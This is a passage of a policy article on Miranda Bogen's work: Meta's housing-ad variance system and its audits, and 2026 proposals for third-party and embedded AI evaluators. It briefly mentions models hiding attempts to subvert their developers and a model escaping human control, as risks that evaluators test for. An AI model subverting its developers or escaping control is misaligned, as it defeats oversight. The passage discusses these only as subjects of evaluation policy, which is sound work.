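Using the eligible audience as the baseline settles the argument about trained nursery teachers by ignoring their training. Bogen and her co-authors wrote that Meta had agreed on this baseline with the government, but left open whether it should account for people's interests and noted that employment law considers qualifications. Forrester's *Advertisers Beware*, an analyst's commentary, made nearly the opposite objection, that the eligible audience may itself reflect historical inequality. Meta's choice seems reasonable for housing ads, since anyone may need a home and the settlement also restricts how advertisers can narrow the audience, but it is harder to defend for a job that requires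 a licence.

### Targets and results

The Justice Department announced that by the end of 2023 Meta would bring 91.7% of housing ads within 10% variance for sex, and 81.0% for estimated race. These targets applied to ads with more than about 1,000 impressions, with slightly lower ones for smaller ads. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covered May to August of that year:

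| Ads with over 1,000 impressions | Target for May–August 2023 | Result | Target for end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 87.2% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 79.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61.0% |

Meta had thus reached its December targets by August. Guidehouse calculated the same percentages as Meta, but it started from totals that Meta had supplied, so it checked Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts. It also ran Meta's procedure on artificial data, where 39.2% of ads were within 5% for race when it measured the whole eligible audience, compared with 43.6% when it used samples drawn by Meta's method. Guidehouse still considered the samples large enough. Bogen was running the AI Governance Lab by the time Guidehouse issued this review.

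### An outside test of the VRS

In 2025 Aleksandra Korolova, one of Bogen's co-authors from the 2019 experiment, helped test the system Bogen had worked on. Imana, Shen, Korolova and John Heidemann again bought ads as ordinary customers and used North Carolina voter records to infer viewers' race. They ran each ad twice, once with the label "housing", which turns the VRS on, and once without a label. Meta forbids advertisers to hide that an ad is for housing, so they used ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They ran 36 pairs, and each ad in a pair ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

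The VRS reduced racial variance. All 18 ads in the race tests were more than 10% away from the eligible audience without the system, but with it all 18 were within 10%, and 15 were within 5%. For sex, 15 of 18 ads were within 5% even without the VRS, which suggests that the system may have contributed little to Meta's high scores for sex.

The team had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so it estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the VRS on. This method is partly circular because it assumes the VRS works. But a separate estimate, based on how many people on the uploaded lists had Meta accounts, gave almost the same figures, so the finding on race looks sound.

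Despite the improvement, ads with the VRS on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02% more for each thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both measured groups saw less of it. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. A smaller gap does little to help people who no longer see an ad for a flat.

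However, labeling an ad as housing may do more than turn on the VRS. Meta also said it was removing sensitive inputs from the software that predicts who will respond to housing, job and credit ads. If that makes the predictions less accurate, it could raise costs by itself. The two versions of each ad also went to different people, to keep the versions from competing with each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The added cost is probably real, but the VRS may not cause all of it.

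Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where it had no legal targets to meet. The team found that it had little effect on them. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without a label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label. This was only one ad, run on three audiences, but the result fits the view that Meta did more where it was under court oversight.

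Imana and colleagues also criticised the terms of the settlement. The settlement counts impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times can have zero variance. It also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. Meta could in principle leave out the largest housing ads and still meet its 81% target for race. The researchers did not show that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse was not checking for it.

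As an alternative, they split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did, which shows that an audience can be made fairer without making it smaller. Bogen and her co-authors had considered a similar proposal in 2023 and objected that laws or company rules against using demographic characteristics directly might make it impossible. Imana and colleagues replied that Meta could infer those characteristics, as it already does to measure variance. That solves the technical problem but not the legal one, because spending money according to a person's estimated race is much closer to what discrimination law restricts than measuring a total is.

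Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running since. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, but unless the court extended the settlement, the company no longer has to bring a fixed share of them within 10% or pay an outside reviewer to check.

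## CDT: research on audits, unlearning and personalised AI

At CDT, Bogen has worked mainly on how useful outside checks on companies are and what would make a company change its behaviour after a bad result. Guidehouse's review of Meta illustrates the problem.

### Two scales for judging an assessment

People who want oversight of AI use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) starts with the purpose of an assessment, which may be to help people understand a system, judge whether its safeguards are adequate, inform outsiders, or push somebody to act. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from a system, can serve more than one of these purposes, and its design should depend on which. A company looking for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people using the system freely, while one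 checking a single safeguard may do better with a few specialists and a fixed procedure.

Bogen then placed assessments on two scales. The first is scope, which runs from open-ended exploration to a single test:

| Scope | What the assessor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | What harm could this system do? | Interviews with people it might affect |
| Structured | How does it do against a known list of harms? | A review using the US standards institute's list of generative AI risks |
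| Focused | How does it contribute to one particular harm? | A study of its role in spreading intimate images without consent |
| Specific | Does it meet this requirement? | A measurement of how toxic a model's outputs are |

The second scale is independence, meaning how little control the company has over what the assessor examines, asks and publishes. The two scales vary separately. The red-teamers for OpenAI's model GPT-4o had a broad scope, which was to explore its capabilities and look for new risks, but OpenAI set their instructions. Guidehouse's review of the VRS was specific and moderately independent, since Meta paid for it. The 2019 experiment on Facebook's ads focused on one harm and was highly independent.

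The more independent auditors are, the less access they tend to have, as Bogen had found at Upturn and Meta. She does not think any one arrangement solves this, and recommends that companies and outside auditors share their findings, so that outsiders can build on internal tests and companies can investigate what outsiders find.

A narrow test with a defined limit is the easiest to enforce, because a failure can trigger a duty to fix the system or keep it off the market. But it can miss the harm that matters most, and Bogen warns against settling on a metric too early. Broad exploration may catch that harm, but companies can dismiss the results as unscientific or steer the exercise away from their worst problems. Bogen recommends that assessors decide what counts as a worrying result before they run the test, to prevent a common evasion.

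The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit and give the auditor all the necessary data. The auditor concludes with a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Bogen expected these audits to have trouble producing the right fixes because the law does not specify how a platform should deal with particular risks.

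### Can auditing AI become a profession?

Even a well-designed assessment depends on the person doing it. In *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen asked whether AI assurance should become a profession, with training, certificates and a code of conduct. They use "assurance" to cover work that measures and reports how trustworthy an AI system is. Lara Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that ran the project with CDT.

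The team interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. They broadly agreed that assurance means checking claims about a system's performance and risks, and that it requires technical and legal knowledge and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs. Some wanted formal standards to make the work consistent, while others had found that standards limited what they could examine. Many supported certification but could not agree on who should issue it, and some doubted that it would improve the work.

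They expected regulation and market demand to drive the profession's growth. By July 2025 regulation looked unreliable, because congressional leaders had just tried and failed to ban state AI laws for a decade, and a planned British AI bill was in doubt. Groves and colleagues therefore recommended that assessors show clients how assurance helps their business, and that governments encourage buyers of AI to rely on it. They also proposed standards tailored to particular uses and separate certification tracks, since auditing a bank's software takes different knowledge from auditing a social network.

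Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements within a field but not how common each view is. People who sell or teach assurance also have an interest in its growth. The recommendation to appeal to clients' business interests is realistic, but it is in tension with the aim of accountability, because a client seeking good publicity will not want the strictest assessor. Groves and colleagues recognised some of this risk and called for strong professional norms alongside formal rules.

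Their glossary also distinguishes second-party assessors, who have a contract with the company they assess, from third-party assessors, who do not. They admitted that this distinction is often unclear in practice. It became important a year later.

### The 2026 debate over outside testing

By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for outside scrutiny. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether a company kept its safety commitments, according to Rubio-Licht. Elon Musk wanted companies to test one another's models. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already suggested an industry standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

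Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva published two articles on 15 September. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several competing designs for third-party assessment. Some proposals require audits of particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Others would license a market of private verifiers, set up a single testing body, have a government agency approve models before release, or place outsiders inside the companies. It calls all of these "third-party", including arrangements that Groves and colleagues would have called second-party.

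They supported outside assessment because it can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks. But they warned that a bad system could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or protect companies more than the public. Broadband Breakfast reports that they also warned that companies might capture their assessors, and that complicated requirements only established firms can afford to meet might become "regulatory moats". Industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, so they could leave out discrimination and other harms to civil rights.

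Their example of a failure was New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. They wrote that its scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The law requires an annual bias audit based on a simple ratio. If software passes 12% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants, the women's impact ratio is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. It covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age, which is the subject of the Workday case. Employers also have a lot of discretion to decide that their software falls outside the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software.

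Bogen made the same point about consequences to Rubio-Licht. Outside testers can find faults before a model's release, she said, but they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She cited the record of outside assessment in finance and aviation, and named four things that testing needs to go with it. The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, supplies some of each:

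| What Bogen says testing needs | What the FRONTIER Act would provide |
|---|---|
| Standards for measurement | Verifiers propose their own methods, and the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| A way to tell outsiders about failures | Verifiers report to the department and the company simultaneously, and refer imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours |
| Mandatory fixes | The department writes rules on when corrective action is compulsory, and can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
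| Clear responsibilities | A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe, unless it had found the fault and the company ignored its advice |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the verifier access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires it to disclose anything that limited its work. Press reports describe this as embedding evaluators in the companies, but access on request is weaker than having evaluators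 stationed there.

The bill therefore goes well beyond testing, but it answers Bogen's other objection less well. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. Hiring software that unfairly rejected a million women would not meet that definition, though other laws could still address such harm. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not add their own duties on catastrophic-risk audits but could still regulate how businesses use AI, so New York City's hiring law would probably survive.

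Supporters of the bill cite competition in response to concerns about weak standards. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that Congress can't write tests that will keep up with AI, so the law should set the goal and let rival verifiers improve their methods. That is a good reason not to write a single test into law. However, companies would hire their own verifiers, and competition for their business could reward leniency. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but only after a model has failed and somebody has noticed.

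People who want embedded evaluators hope to avoid the trade-off between access and independence. Most outside testers use a model through the same kind of interface as customers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, points out that some risks depend on how a company uses the model internally, such as what its AI agents have permission to do and who monitors them. An evaluator with an employee's access could see this, and might work under tighter security than an outsider would. GovAI wants companies to start now, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

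This kind of access makes evaluators dependent on the companies that host them. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to limit that dependence. The signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and never tie payment to the findings. They also ask each company to host several organisations and let them disagree publicly.

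Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks such rules leave large gaps. He argues that the employment check in the forum's longer set of independence guidelines misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the guidelines can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. The last problem is the hardest to fix. A rule can forbid paying for a good review, but a company that can choose its evaluators each year can reward one by inviting the evaluator back. A regulator that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove much of the pressure to soften reports.

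Some would-be evaluators share Bogen's doubts about consequences. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden attempts to subvert their developers, welcomed the companies' promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but accepted that the scheme "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

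Bogen and these supporters agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both want outside evaluators and think findings need consequences. They differ more on emphasis. GovAI would begin with monitoring, security controls and model alignment, none of which is likely to reveal a biased hiring tool. Concentrating scarce experts on catastrophic risk is defensible if the risk is real, and Bogen does not argue against studying it. She worries that lawmakers will treat this narrower job as the whole of AI oversight. Broadband Breakfast announced her for a Washington panel on AI and catastrophic risk on 1 December, with OpenAI's Caroline Zier among the other speakers.

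### Measurement, unlearning and memory

All these proposals assume that assessors can measure what they care about. In their survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen and her co-authors called it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that do so reliably, and added that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Lab had argued for better tests in *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements*, which borrows two requirements from the social sciences: a test should give consistent results, and it should measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, a toxicity score that rises whenever a text mentions a minority group may be consistent, but it measures the wrong thing. In her CDT guidance on demographic data, Bogen returns to a question from her years at Upturn and Meta: how a company can look for disparities without exposing people to new harm.

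Mandatory fixes may also fail to do what lawmakers intend. Bogen was one of more than thirty co-authors of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), led by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper. The paper distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs. If a woman asks a company to delete a post about her illness from its model, the company could retrain the model without the post, at great expense, but the model might still reveal the illness if other training documents mention it or make it easy to guess. A filter on the outputs is cheaper but leaves the information in the model, where a cleverly worded question might extract it. Removal may therefore not satisfy a law that forbids certain outputs, and suppression may not satisfy one that requires deletion. Neither can control what people do with outputs that look harmless. Cooper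 and colleagues still thought the techniques useful for narrower purposes, so their argument is mainly a warning to lawmakers not to order "unlearning" without saying which result they want.

In her work on personalised AI, Bogen returns to the business she studied at Upturn. In a 2025 essay for *Rising Tide*, the policy researcher Helen Toner's newsletter, she compared the rush to personalise chatbots with the history of social media. In January 2026 she and her CDT colleague Ruchika Joshi argued in *MIT Technology Review* that what AI "remembers" about its users is the next frontier of privacy. An assistant that stores everything together could use a remark about diet, made while planning meals, when the same person later asks about health insurance. In its January newsletter, *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More*, CDT linked the article to its wider work on AI companies'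 finances. Companies that depend on advertising have a reason to keep people talking and to collect as much data as they can. Many chatbot users state their interests and their worries about money and health, so a company has less need to guess them from clicks.
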